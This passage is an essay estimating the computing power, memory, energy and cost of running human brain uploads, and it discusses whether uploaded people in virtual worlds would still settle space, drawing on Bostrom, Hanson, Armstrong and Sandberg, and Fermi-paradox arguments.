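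In the more detailed of two models that Zanichelli and colleagues consider, each neuron has five compartments with their own voltages, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Updating 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, at about eight operations each, takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. Most of this work is wasted, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second and its synapses need little updating in between. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives would cut the total to roughly 3 × 10^17, which about 5,000 Nvidia H100 processors could handle.

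Memory is the bigger problem. For each synapse, the computer has to store its strength, the neuron it leads to and enough of its recent history to allow learning. At 20 bytes per synapse, that comes to 3.4 petabytes (3.4 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the upload would fill about 40,000 of them. If engineers could leave out the weakest half of the synapses, the upload would need about 20,000 chips. Leaving out the weakest three-quarters would reduce that to about 10,000. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after such cuts, and some of the weak synapses might hold a person's fainter memories.

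Schons also arrives at 20,000 processors, although he assumes the simplest possible neurons. Simpler neurons need less arithmetic, but the number of synapses to store stays the same. Zanichelli and colleagues had in mind a cluster more like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. Even their more detailed model left out long-term learning.

Chips also have to exchange data about which neurons have fired. According to Schons, this communication was the main reason Fudan University's simulation ran so slowly. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) had the same difficulty when they ran 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. Their messages averaged 357 bytes, but the network works best with several thousand bytes at a time, so sending each message separately would have used only about 4% of its capacity. They bundled messages going the same way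 and sent many of them early, using the time that real nerve signals spend travelling.

Feng and colleagues saved memory by having the computer regenerate synapses from random numbers whenever it needed them. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to about a fifth. Regenerating synapses works for a generic brain whose detailed wiring is random, but it couldn't work for an upload, because the computer would have to store that person's actual synapses.

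Adding chips can slow a simulation down. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a small patch of cortex with 77,000 neurons. It ran 22.7 times faster than real tissue on four chips, a record, but only 15.6 times faster on eight. Communication takes a lot of resources in brains too. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the energy neurons use goes to communication rather than computation.

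### Power and money

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would use 14 megawatts before cooling. The world uses about 2.4 kilowatts of primary energy per person, including all the fuel and power for homes, transport, farms and factories. An upload would use about 5,800 times as much energy as the average embodied person. Cooling and the heat lost in gas power stations could raise the ratio above 10,000. The ratio is smaller for people in rich countries. An American uses nearly four times the world average, so uploading one would multiply their energy use by about 1,500.

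The experiment by Schöfmann and colleagues allows a rough check of the first estimate. Their chips used about 13 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) to deliver one signal to one synapse. With 170 trillion synapses each receiving one signal a second, a human brain would need 2.2 megawatts. At the higher firing rate in their simulation, it would need about 7 megawatts. These figures are for very simple neurons that don't learn, and they ignore the difficulty of connecting the roughly two million chips a whole brain would need. They are still within a factor of seven of the first estimate, which is close for such different methods.

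Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. That averages 55 gigawatts, enough to run roughly 4,000 uploads if data centres did nothing else. The world's AI chips, which Epoch AI estimated were equivalent to just over 15 million H100s, would run only about 750.

Renting an H100 costs around $2 an hour, so running an upload on about 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. Copying a lawyer who earned $100 an hour would lose money until the price fell 400-fold. The owner of the chips could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model on them.

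### How far the cost could fall

The energy needed to run an upload would have to halve 12 to 13 times to match an embodied person's energy use. Sandberg cites Koomey's law, a historical trend in which the energy used per operation halved every 1.57 years. At that rate, uploads would reach the match in 20 years. Krauss assumed a halving every three years, which would take 38 years. The energy efficiency of brain simulations has recently improved a little faster than Koomey's law. In the comparison by Schöfmann and colleagues, the energy per signal falls from about 600 nanojoules in a 2019 study to 13 in their own, though some teams measured whole circuit boards and others only the chips.

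Memory speed may improve more slowly than arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, chips' peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the speed at which they read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between them 1.4-fold in the same interval. At those rates, ten years would make arithmetic 243 times faster, memory about 10 times and links about 5 times. The hardware running an upload would spend much of its time waiting for data, so the cost of running the upload would probably fall more slowly than chips' peak speeds suggest.

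Whether uploads save energy depends heavily on when the first one is made. If that happens in 2125, the neuroscientists' median forecast for a human emulation, computers will have had a century to improve. If AI makes uploading possible within a few years, the first uploads will have to run on hardware much like today's. The population argument holds only if uploading comes before a cure for ageing, but the sooner it comes, the less likely uploads are to save energy.

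Sandberg suggests that special-purpose hardware might cut energy use further, by a factor of 10 to 100, and simpler equations for neurons by another 100. A standard detailed model takes about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, while a simpler one takes 13. The simpler equations wouldn't reduce the memory needed to store the synapses, so they would help much less once memory was the limit. Some special-purpose chips help with memory by storing synapses next to the circuits that use them, as brains do. Hala Point, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories, has 128 billion synapses, so simulating a human brain would take about 1,300 of them. But Schöfmann and colleagues point out that chips of this kind restrict how the neurons can behave.

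The biggest possible saving would come from not modelling every synapse. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on the regular blocks of numbers that AI models use, but only about a fifteenth of that on irregular calculations like those in a brain model. If 10^15 is enough, a mind would need between 1 and 15 of these chips. They would use 0.7 to 10 kilowatts, and the lower figure is less than an embodied person uses.

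Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities, which is a different problem from reproducing a particular person. An AI system can translate text, for example, without containing anyone's memories. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a similar figure, 10^16, as a unit of comparison, and cautions that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind.

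Engineers could try to combine the two by training a small network to imitate a full emulation. The network could probably predict a few seconds of a person's behaviour, but capturing how that person's beliefs and attachments would change over ten years would be much harder. To collect even one subjective year of training data, engineers would have to run the full emulation for a year, which would cost $350 million on today's hardware. The network might also be only a simulation, like the program trained on a diary, and the original person would have less reason to expect to survive as that network.

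### The brain and Landauer's limit

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly 1/700,000 of the power the 20,000 chips would use. Sandberg quotes an estimate that delivering a signal to a synapse takes 10^-14 joules, less than a millionth of what Schöfmann and colleagues' chips needed. So physics allows a mind to run on very little power, although engineers may never build a computer that runs one as efficiently as living cells do.

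The physicist Rolf Landauer found a lower limit on the energy a computer must use when it erases information. To erase one bit, it must give off at least

E = kT ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

This makes it possible to calculate the least power that the detailed brain model could use. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) explains that an operation on numbers of N bits erases about N bits in an ideal design and N log N in a more realistic one. With 32-bit numbers, that is 32 bits or 160. Even without the trick of updating synapses only when signals arrive, the minimum power would be

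1.4 × 10^19 × 32 × 2.87 × 10^-21 ≈ 1.3 watts

or about 6 watts with the more realistic design. Both are less than the brain itself uses. An H100 spends roughly 100 million times the minimum on each 32-bit operation, so Landauer's limit will not be what stops uploads from becoming cheap. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as conceptual yardsticks, far beyond current hardware.

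The limit applies only to erasing information, so reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Sandberg notes, however, that correcting their errors uses energy unless the computers are extremely slow and cold. Cooling an ordinary computer lowers T, but on Earth refrigeration would use at least as much energy as it saved.

The table compares these estimates with an embodied person's 2.4 kilowatts and shows how many uploads could run at each level on the electricity that data centres used in 2025.

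| Basis | Power per upload | Compared with an embodied person | Uploads run on 485 TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 14 MW | 5,800 times as much | 4,000 |
| Energy per signal in Schöfmann and colleagues' test | 2.2–7 MW | 900–3,000 times | 8,000–25,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure, if it were enough for a person | 0.7–10 kW | 0.3–4 times | 5–80 million |
| As efficient as a brain | 20 W | 1/120 | 2.8 billion |
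| Landauer's limit, detailed model | 1.3–6 W | 1/1,800–1/400 | 9–43 billion |

### What a virtual world adds and saves

At first, simulating an upload's surroundings would take far less power than running the brain model. A high-end gaming graphics card uses roughly 500 watts, less than a 20,000th of what the upload's chips would use. A virtual mansion need not take much more power than a virtual bedsit, because the computer has to render only what somebody is looking at, and uploads could share the same streets and weather. If engineers made brain models as efficient as brains, though, simulating the world at 500 watts would take 25 times as much power as running the person living in it.

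Simulating an upload's body could take more computing power than simulating its surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two views of how accurate the body must be. One is that the computer would have to model each person's body in detail, because reflexes and skills depend on the exact proportions of a person's limbs, and moods depend on their own hormones. The other is that a generic body would be enough, since people who lose a limb or need artificial hearing are still themselves. Nobody knows how much body chemistry an upload would need, but it could be more than a game engine provides.

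The savings are largest for farmland. Farms and pastures cover about 4.8 billion hectares, or nearly 0.6 hectares per person, far more than homes and roads do. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre, allowing for nights and clouds, powering one upload at 14 megawatts would take 140 hectares of panels, about 240 times as much land as it takes to feed a person. An upload running on about 58 kilowatts would need only as much land as it takes to feed a person, but would still use 24 times as much energy as an embodied person. As uploads became more efficient, they could therefore save land long before they saved energy. Panels can also go in deserts that can't be farmed, and nuclear or gas power stations need much less land than solar farms.

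Uploads would still depend on power stations, mines, chip factories and repair crews, and embodied people or robots would have to do the physical work. If each chip lasted five years on average, an upload running on 20,000 chips would have about 11 chip failures a day and need 4,000 new chips a year. A copy of its data would protect it from a broken chip but not from a long collapse of the chip industry. Farmers could still grow food for embodied people without microchips.

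### Running slowly and pausing

If computers were scarce, uploads could run slowly instead of dying. An upload at a tenth of normal speed would do a tenth as many calculations a day, but on today's hardware the saving would be smaller than that suggests, because the computer would still have to hold every synapse in memory. A slow upload could, however, use slower, cheaper memory. Each part of the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used has eight times as much of this ordinary memory as fast memory.

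Slow uploads would have trouble dealing with embodied people. At the Fudan simulation's speed, 1/120 of real time, an upload would take two hours to experience a one-minute phone call. A community of uploads running at the same speed wouldn't notice anything wrong among themselves, but the outside world would seem to move 120 times faster than normal.

Running uploads faster than a brain is harder. If a computer updates its simulated neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, an upload running 1,000 times faster than a brain would need an update every ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so signals could not cross a large data centre between updates. With present chips and cables, uploads could probably run at no more than about five times normal speed. The much faster uploads that some writers imagine would need far smaller computers.

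Uploads could also pause. At the central estimate of 1.6 petabytes, a paused upload would fit on 80 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which use no electricity when switched off. Cloud storage at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $32,000 a month, less than running the upload for an hour.

Pausing an upload saves resources, but the upload experiences nothing while paused. An upload run slowly experiences less per calendar year. If 8 billion uploads took turns on hardware that could run 4,000 at once, each would be awake for about 16 seconds a year. Pausing would be most useful for waiting until computers are cheaper, provided that someone maintained the drives and had a reason to switch the person back on.

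### Cheaper uploads and more of them

More efficient computers haven't reduced the total energy used for computing because, as Sandberg notes, computing capacity has grown about as fast as efficiency. The same could happen with uploads. Their total energy use would fall only if the energy used per upload fell faster than the number of uploads grew.

If uploads were as energy-efficient as brains, and everyone alive today uploaded once and gave up their body, the 8.2 billion uploads would use about 160 gigawatts, less than 1% of the energy humanity uses now. Premise 4 would then have the effect its supporters want. But a trillion such uploads would use about as much energy as humanity does now, and with Hanson's monthly doubling, 8 billion would become a trillion in about seven months.

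Cheaper hardware would also encourage this growth. At $40,000 an hour, almost nobody could earn enough to pay for a copy, so cost would limit numbers better than most laws. At $5 an hour, many could, unless AI did the same work for less. At a few cents an hour, people could afford copies for company or out of curiosity. The efficiency gains that would let an upload use fewer resources than a body would therefore also remove the main economic barrier to making billions more uploads.

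Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than a shortage of computing power will. He thinks there could be billions by 2050. The digital minds he counts are AI systems such as virtual friends and assistants, which need much less computing power than a copy of a brain, so his forecast can't be applied directly to uploads. If uploads ever needed as little, demand would probably limit their number more than hardware would.

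Even if uploads are never copied, the saving still depends on when people upload. Deathbed uploads free no more food or housing than ordinary deaths do, so all the electricity they use is extra. If the 62 million people who die each year all became deathbed uploads, and each ran on 20 watts, the world would need another 1.2 gigawatts every year, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. At 2.4 kilowatts each, it would need another 120 such reactors every year.

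## Whether people in virtual worlds would still settle space

The idea that immortal people would need other planets is older than spaceflight. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian librarian and religious philosopher who died in 1903, thought humanity's common task was to abolish death and then use science to bring back everyone who had ever died. He expected people to settle other worlds because Earth could not hold them all.

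The arithmetic supports Fedorov. Roughly 117 billion people have ever been born. If all of them were alive, each would have about 1,300 square metres of land, including deserts and Antarctica, which is less than a quarter of the farmland that feeds one person today. But if they were all uploads as energy-efficient as brains, they would use about 2.3 terawatts, or 12% of the energy humanity uses now. As long as nobody copied them, Fedorov's immortals could live in virtual worlds without needing other planets.

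### Reasons to stay

A virtual planet takes up only as much room as the computer that runs it. An upload who moved to Mars would still live inside a computer, and could have had the same house and view on Earth.

Distance also matters more to fast minds. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. To an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed, that delay would feel like 21 minutes, and the reply would take another 21.

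| From Earth to | One-way delay | How it feels at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| The other side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 1 minute |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 2–15 days |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |

An upload who wanted to keep up with friends, markets or research would therefore want to live near everyone else, but they could do so away from Earth. A dense cluster of computers orbiting near the Sun would have short internal delays and far more sunlight. The delay wouldn't bother people who ran at normal speed, or who were leaving to get away from everybody.

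Staying would be easier still if a virtual economy could grow without using more energy. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy tests this idea for the ordinary economy. He supposes that energy and materials have stopped growing and make up half of all spending. If the economy still grew tenfold every century, they would make up 5% of spending after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and power would be almost free, but he points out that one person could then buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that growth would have to stop.

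Uploads would need electricity and hardware to run. A few billion well-off uploads could probably live with a fixed supply of both, because a bigger virtual mansion takes so little extra computing. In Hanson's upload economy, though, most workers could afford little besides hardware. Each new copy would need more hardware, and Earth would eventually run out of room.

### The transcension hypothesis

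The futurist John Smart thinks staying is part of how civilisations develop, as well as a sensible choice. In *The Transcension Hypothesis*, Smart (2011) proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers, ending in something like a black hole. He compares civilisations to identical twins, who differ in countless details but grow up through the same stages. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) still described advanced intelligence as possibly "developmentally-fated" to go this way.

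The main weakness of the hypothesis is that it requires everyone to make the same choice. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a theory of this kind has to hold for every member of a civilisation, whatever they value now or come to value later. It also has to hold for every other civilisation, though they may be very different kinds of being and have never been in contact. If a civilisation has 1,000 factions able to launch a starship, and each has a 99% chance of never wanting to, the chance that none ever wants to is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

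In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), Smart calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare, just as few organisms fail late in their development. He allows that immature civilisations may produce a few brief broadcasts and small engineering projects.

But embryos develop reliably because natural selection has weeded out the ones that didn't, over a vast number of generations. Nothing comparable has happened to civilisations, unless universes reproduce and pass on the tendency. Smart thinks advanced civilisations might replicate universes, but there is no evidence that any have.

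A weaker version of his idea, that most people would prefer inner space, is much more believable. That preference would be enough to relieve crowding, but it wouldn't keep outer space empty. If one faction in 1,000 left to settle it and kept multiplying, its descendants could eventually outnumber everyone who stayed.

### Reasons to leave

The most obvious reason for people in virtual worlds to settle space is energy. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of it. Uninhabited asteroids and small planets also contain a great deal of metal and silicon. A virtual Mars can contain only what its programmers know or make up, so anyone curious about the real one has to send something there.

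Safety is another reason to settle space, because a war, an asteroid or the collapse of the chip industry could destroy every upload on Earth. Stored copies would not be enough to protect uploads from the loss of Earth. They would also need a settlement that could make its own chips. It would not need many residents, so safety is a reason for an outpost but not for mass migration.

In *Nautilus*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that settling the universe could make human annihilation more likely. People in distant settlements might become very different kinds of beings, with no shared government to stop them attacking one another. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this picture largely flawed and warns that believing it could delay or prevent a flourishing future. Light-speed delays make distant settlements hard to govern, but they also make it hard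 to destroy all of them by surprise. Torres's worry is most serious if a weapon can be copied and sent as easily as an upload.

The largest claim for settling space comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. Stars are burning now in places where nobody uses their energy, and he estimates how many lives that energy could support. He takes the local supercluster of galaxies to contain 10^13 stars. Each could power computers doing 10^42 operations a second, and he assumes that a human mind needs 10^17. So each star could support

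10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25 minds

and all of them together 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, every second of delay costs about 10^29 possible lives. With biological humans, at 10 billion per star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second.

By Bostrom's figures, a star can support 10^15 times as many people if they live in computers. Virtual worlds therefore make settling space far more valuable to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. They make it unnecessary only for someone who just wants room for people who already exist.

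Bostrom concludes that humanity should not hurry to settle space. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who accepts his whole argument should care a great deal about whether settlement ever happens, but very little about whether it starts this century or in 1,000 years. His argument is therefore compatible with the claim that uploading makes settlement less urgent.

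Bostrom's argument also depends on contested ethics. He assumes that the extra lives would be worth living and that it is a loss if they never begin. On the view that we owe something only to people who exist or will exist, leaving space unsettled is not a tragedy. He says people who hold this view have some reason to hurry, because faster progress might let those alive today survive to enjoy the benefits. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) leaves open whether the expected value of the future is positive.

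### How much heat Earth can take

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. At present this hardly matters. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put humanity's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. But waste heat grows with energy use, and switching to nuclear fusion or any other clean fuel would not eliminate it.

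Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If waste heat adds Q watts per square metre, the simple climate model that Balbi and Lingam use gives a warming of

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

degrees, where 288 kelvins (15 °C) is Earth's average temperature. The fourth root appears because a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts. If that grows by 2.3% a year, close to the historical rate, it reaches P terawatts after

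t = ln(P/20) / ln(1.023)

years. The table applies these formulas to the danger points Balbi and Lingam discuss, and adds the case in which energy use doubles every month, as it might in Hanson's upload economy.

| Warming from waste heat | Power use | At 1% a year | At 2.3% a year | Doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C: biodiversity could collapse | 10,000 TW | 630 years | 280 years | 9 months |
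| 12 °C: large areas too hot for most mammals | 22,000 TW | 700 years | 310 years | 10 months |
| 42 °C: Earth starts losing its water | 88,000 TW | 840 years | 370 years | 12 months |
| 54 °C: waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 121,000 TW | 880 years | 380 years | 13 months |

These calculations are not forecasts. Murphy does a similar one, starting from 18 terawatts, to show how absurd it is to extend past growth far into the future. He expects energy use to stop growing long before waste heat becomes a real concern.

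Better engineering would not delay these dates for long. Cutting waste heat to a tenth without using less energy would delay each date by about 100 years at 2.3% growth, but by only about three months if energy use doubled monthly. Solar panels on the ground add less heat than other sources, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they can't collect more sunlight than reaches them. People could also shade the planet with mirrors in space, but that would itself be a large space project.

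If uploads were as efficient as brains, 10,000 terawatts would run about 500 trillion of them, more than 60,000 times today's population. If each upload copied itself once a month, 8 billion uploads would reach that number in 16 months. With no copying and low birth rates, a world of 20 billion uploads would use only 0.4 terawatts, so heat would never force anyone to leave Earth. On the hardware of 2026, fewer than a billion uploads would produce 10,000 terawatts of heat.

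Balbi and Lingam suggest that a growing civilisation could move its energy use into space. For uploads, this would mean moving the computers they run on. They might notice only a slight delay on calls to Earth, so a population that had never wanted to settle space could end up there to keep its computers cool.

Computers are hard to cool in space because a vacuum carries no heat away, so they can only radiate it. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides. One upload on 2026 hardware would need 1.5 hectares of panel, but an upload as energy-efficient as a brain would need only a panel about 15 centimetres square.

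### Why space cannot keep up with exponential growth

Moving into space would raise the limit enormously, but exponential growth would soon reach the new one. Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would equal the entire output of the Sun in about 1,300 years and that of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could reach most of those stars in time.

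If energy use doubled every month, it would exceed the Sun's output in 44 months, before a radio message sent at the start could reach the nearest star.

The underlying problem is geometric. Nobody can travel faster than light, so after t years settlers can have reached, at most, a sphere with a radius of t light-years. Its volume is

V = (4/3)πt³

cubic light-years. When t doubles, the volume increases only eightfold. The growth rate of the volume is 3/t, so it falls as the settlers get further out. After 10 years of expansion at the speed of light, the volume is growing by about 30% a year, and after 1,000 years by 0.3%.

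A civilisation whose energy needs grew by 2.3% a year could keep up only until the growth rate of its settled volume, 3/t, fell to 0.023, about 130 years after departure. If its needs doubled every month, the volume would be growing too slowly after about four months, before the settlers had reached another star. In either case, energy per person would then fall unless the population stopped growing.

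Real settlers would do worse than the formula allows. They would travel more slowly than light, and most of the volume they reached would be empty. The Milky Way is a disc about 1,000 light-years thick in most places, so once they had filled its thickness, the number of stars they reached would grow only with the square of time. Because the universe is expanding faster and faster, most of the distant galaxies are already out of reach.

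Settling space can't replace a limit on copying uploaded minds. Space could support vastly more people, but a population that doubles on a fixed schedule would eventually be as crowded there as it had been on Earth.

### Uploads as travellers

Uploading would make settling space both easier and less necessary. A ship with a biological crew has to carry air, water, food and shielding that will last the whole trip. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a ship with several human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes.

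An upload's data would weigh almost nothing. The most compact storage Armstrong and Sandberg can reasonably imagine is a diamond made of two types of carbon atom, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. One gram would hold 5 × 10^22 bits. They allow 100 terabytes for each brain's connections, so a gram could hold everyone in Britain. If an upload needed 4 petabytes, roughly the size of a detailed brain model, a gram would hold about 1.6 million people. Nobody can make such a diamond, but DNA can store about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, so 4 petabytes would weigh 35 millionths of a gram.

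The computer needed to run the upload is much heavier, and would need 14 megawatts if built with 2026 hardware, so early travellers would probably make the trip switched off. More efficient uploads could run slowly instead. A voyage to the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light takes 42 years, but would feel like about 15 days to an upload running at a thousandth of normal speed.

Low weight matters because a starship has to carry the fuel it uses to slow down. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design for a fusion rocket that travels at 80% of the speed of light, every gram that lands needs about half a tonne at launch, nearly all of it fuel.

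Once there is a computer and a receiver at the destination, later travellers don't need a ship at all. Sending 4 petabytes at one gigabit a second takes

4 × 10^15 × 8 / 10^9 = 3.2 × 10^7 seconds

or about a year. Someone who started transmitting to the nearest star today would arrive in a little over five years, with no experience of the journey. At 100 terabytes the transmission would take only nine days.

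Sending a gigabit a second over that distance would be very difficult because a beam spreads as it travels. At ten times the distance, the same dish picks up a hundredth of the power. A ship also has to carry the first receiver there. Transmission only copies an upload, so if the original keeps running at home, sending settlers doesn't reduce the population there.

### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* contains the most striking estimate of how cheap settlement could become. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know whether one civilisation could reach every galaxy that is still within range. They worked through it in four steps:

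1. Robots put a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. They turn the material into more solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which provide power for faster mining. If each batch takes five years to process, Mercury is gone in about 31 years, and most of it disappears in the last four.
2. The collectors, known as a Dyson swarm, capture much of the Sun's light and turn a third of its output into usable power.
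3. Electromagnetic launchers fire probes directly at distant galaxies. Each carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid.
4. On arrival, the machines build their own swarm and send probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

With fusion rockets for braking, the probes could travel at 80% of the speed of light and reach about 760 million galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg plan for two probes per galaxy in case one hits a speck of dust. Launching them all would take 1.37 × 10^30 joules, which the swarm would supply in six hours. They joke about a President of the Solar System asking everyone to switch off their virtual reality for that long.

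In practice nobody would have to switch anything off. A group with a thousandth of the swarm's power could launch the same probes in 250 days. This seriously weakens any claim that virtual worlds would keep a whole civilisation at home, because people who wanted to settle space wouldn't need anyone else's help.

The estimate depends on machines that nobody knows how to build, and its boldest assumption is a self-copying factory that weighs less than a letter. With a 500-tonne factory, based on an older and more conservative design, the fusion launch takes 11,400 years of the swarm's output. That is still short on a galactic timescale, but a small group could no longer do it as a side project. Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are about dust and rocket efficiency. If there were ten times as many large dust grains between galaxies, it would be hard to get beyond our local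 group of galaxies.

They also list reasons to go. Some groups would want to fill the universe with happy lives or spread a religion, and others would want to escape from whoever was in charge. A government might send "police probes" ahead to stop them. Even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might claim them to keep them from a rival. People in a virtual world could still have all these motives, because none of them comes from a shortage of living space.

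### Competition at the frontier

Settlers might not have good lives even if travel is cheap. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) treats settlement as a race. It assumes that settlers have different values, each colony can do what it likes, and whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. Colonies use a star's resources to launch "seeds", which found new colonies further out.

Suppose one colony spends half its resources on pleasant virtual worlds and another spends everything on seeds. The second sends out more seeds, or faster ones, and its descendants reach the next stars first. After enough rounds, the colonies at the front are all descended from those that cared most about speed. Hanson finds that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from each star survives to found a new colony, because if more survived, some colonists could launch fewer but faster seeds and pull ahead.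 The frontier would be very wasteful, and its inhabitants would have little use for virtual luxuries.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this requires many short hops. In their plan, probes fly straight to distant galaxies and then to the stars within them, so there are only about two generations between home and any colony, and selection has little time to change anyone's values. *Space races* adds that the long-range plan was not designed for speed, so competition within a civilisation might still push settlers towards other strategies. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. If one government or agreement controls the first launches, it can choose what kind of settlers go. Otherwise the settlers will probably be whoever is fastest.

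Hanson's earlier paper also supports the case for staying, at least for a while. In two versions of his model, settlers who want as many descendants as possible at the frontier should not leave the solar system until growth at home slows down. If an economy doubles every month, a group that waits a month can build twice as many ships, which arrive only a month later on a voyage of decades. An upload economy growing that fast would therefore have good reason to put off interstellar travel, but it would reach the limits of the solar system within a few years, and the reason for waiting would disappear.

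### What an empty sky can show

If virtual worlds usually kept civilisations at home, that might explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where the aliens were. Armstrong and Sandberg's work makes the lack of evidence harder to explain. If civilisations can travel between galaxies at half the speed of light, settlers who left any of about 2.6 million galaxies two billion years ago could have reached us by now.

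An empty sky is stronger evidence that civilisations stay at home if others are likely to exist. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that all civilisations stay at home and a 50% chance that any civilisation would spread and be visible. Seeing no others should raise the probability that all stay at home to 91% if there is only a 10% chance that we are alone, but to just 53% if there is a 90% chance, because the sky would then probably look empty even if civilisations do spread.

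*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, given how little scientists know about the origins of life and intelligence, it would not be surprising if we were alone in the Milky Way or even in the observable universe. In that case, we would hardly need virtual worlds to explain why we see no alien civilisations. The paper also notes that any such explanation has to apply to nearly every civilisation, because if 99% destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still spread widely enough for us to see them. The same is true if 99% retire into virtual worlds.

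An empty sky doesn't show that nobody has spread through space. Hanson's model predicts large quiet regions behind the frontier, with plenty of unused resources and only a few stragglers hurrying to catch up. Armstrong and Sandberg think settlers could easily hide if they wanted to, since astronomers would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy. The evidence does count against a nearby civilisation that uses energy on a huge scale. Hanson cites observations showing that any civilisations around nearby stars intercept less than 1% of their star's light.

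Another possibility is that digital civilisations are dormant. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. Under Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. Space is now at about 3 kelvins, but the expansion of the universe will cool it to about 3 × 10^-30 kelvins over roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then could power about 10^30 times as much computing as it could today. A biological civilisation could hardly wait that long, but uploads could pause and feel as if no time had passed.

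The hypothesis also requires that some civilisations arose long before ours, took control of large regions and agreed among themselves to wait. They must be able to defend what they hold and sleep without leaving visible signs.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that thermodynamics gives no reason to wait for the universe to cool. A computer that erases a bit has to move disorder somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it must go into the background radiation that fills space, so the temperature of that radiation matters in their argument. But the universe has many other places to put it. For example, an engine running on the heat that flows from a hot rock to a cold one can power the erasing, and the disorder goes into the cold rock. This works until both rocks reach the same temperature, and the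 number of bits erased doesn't depend on how warm space is.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has used up all the matter it can reach. Even then, it could trap some background radiation in a box and use that as a new cold store. If they are right, the sleeping-aliens explanation fails, because civilisations would have no reason to be idle now.

Both sides of this dispute describe civilisations that would want more than one planet. Sandberg and colleagues expect digital minds to expand before they sleep, so that they have plenty of fuel when they wake. Bennett and colleagues think such minds should take control of as much matter as possible, even matter that looks useless. The argument applies to minds that want as much computing as they can get. Uploads who wanted only long and comfortable lives could get by with very little computing, and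 might never have a reason to leave their home planet.
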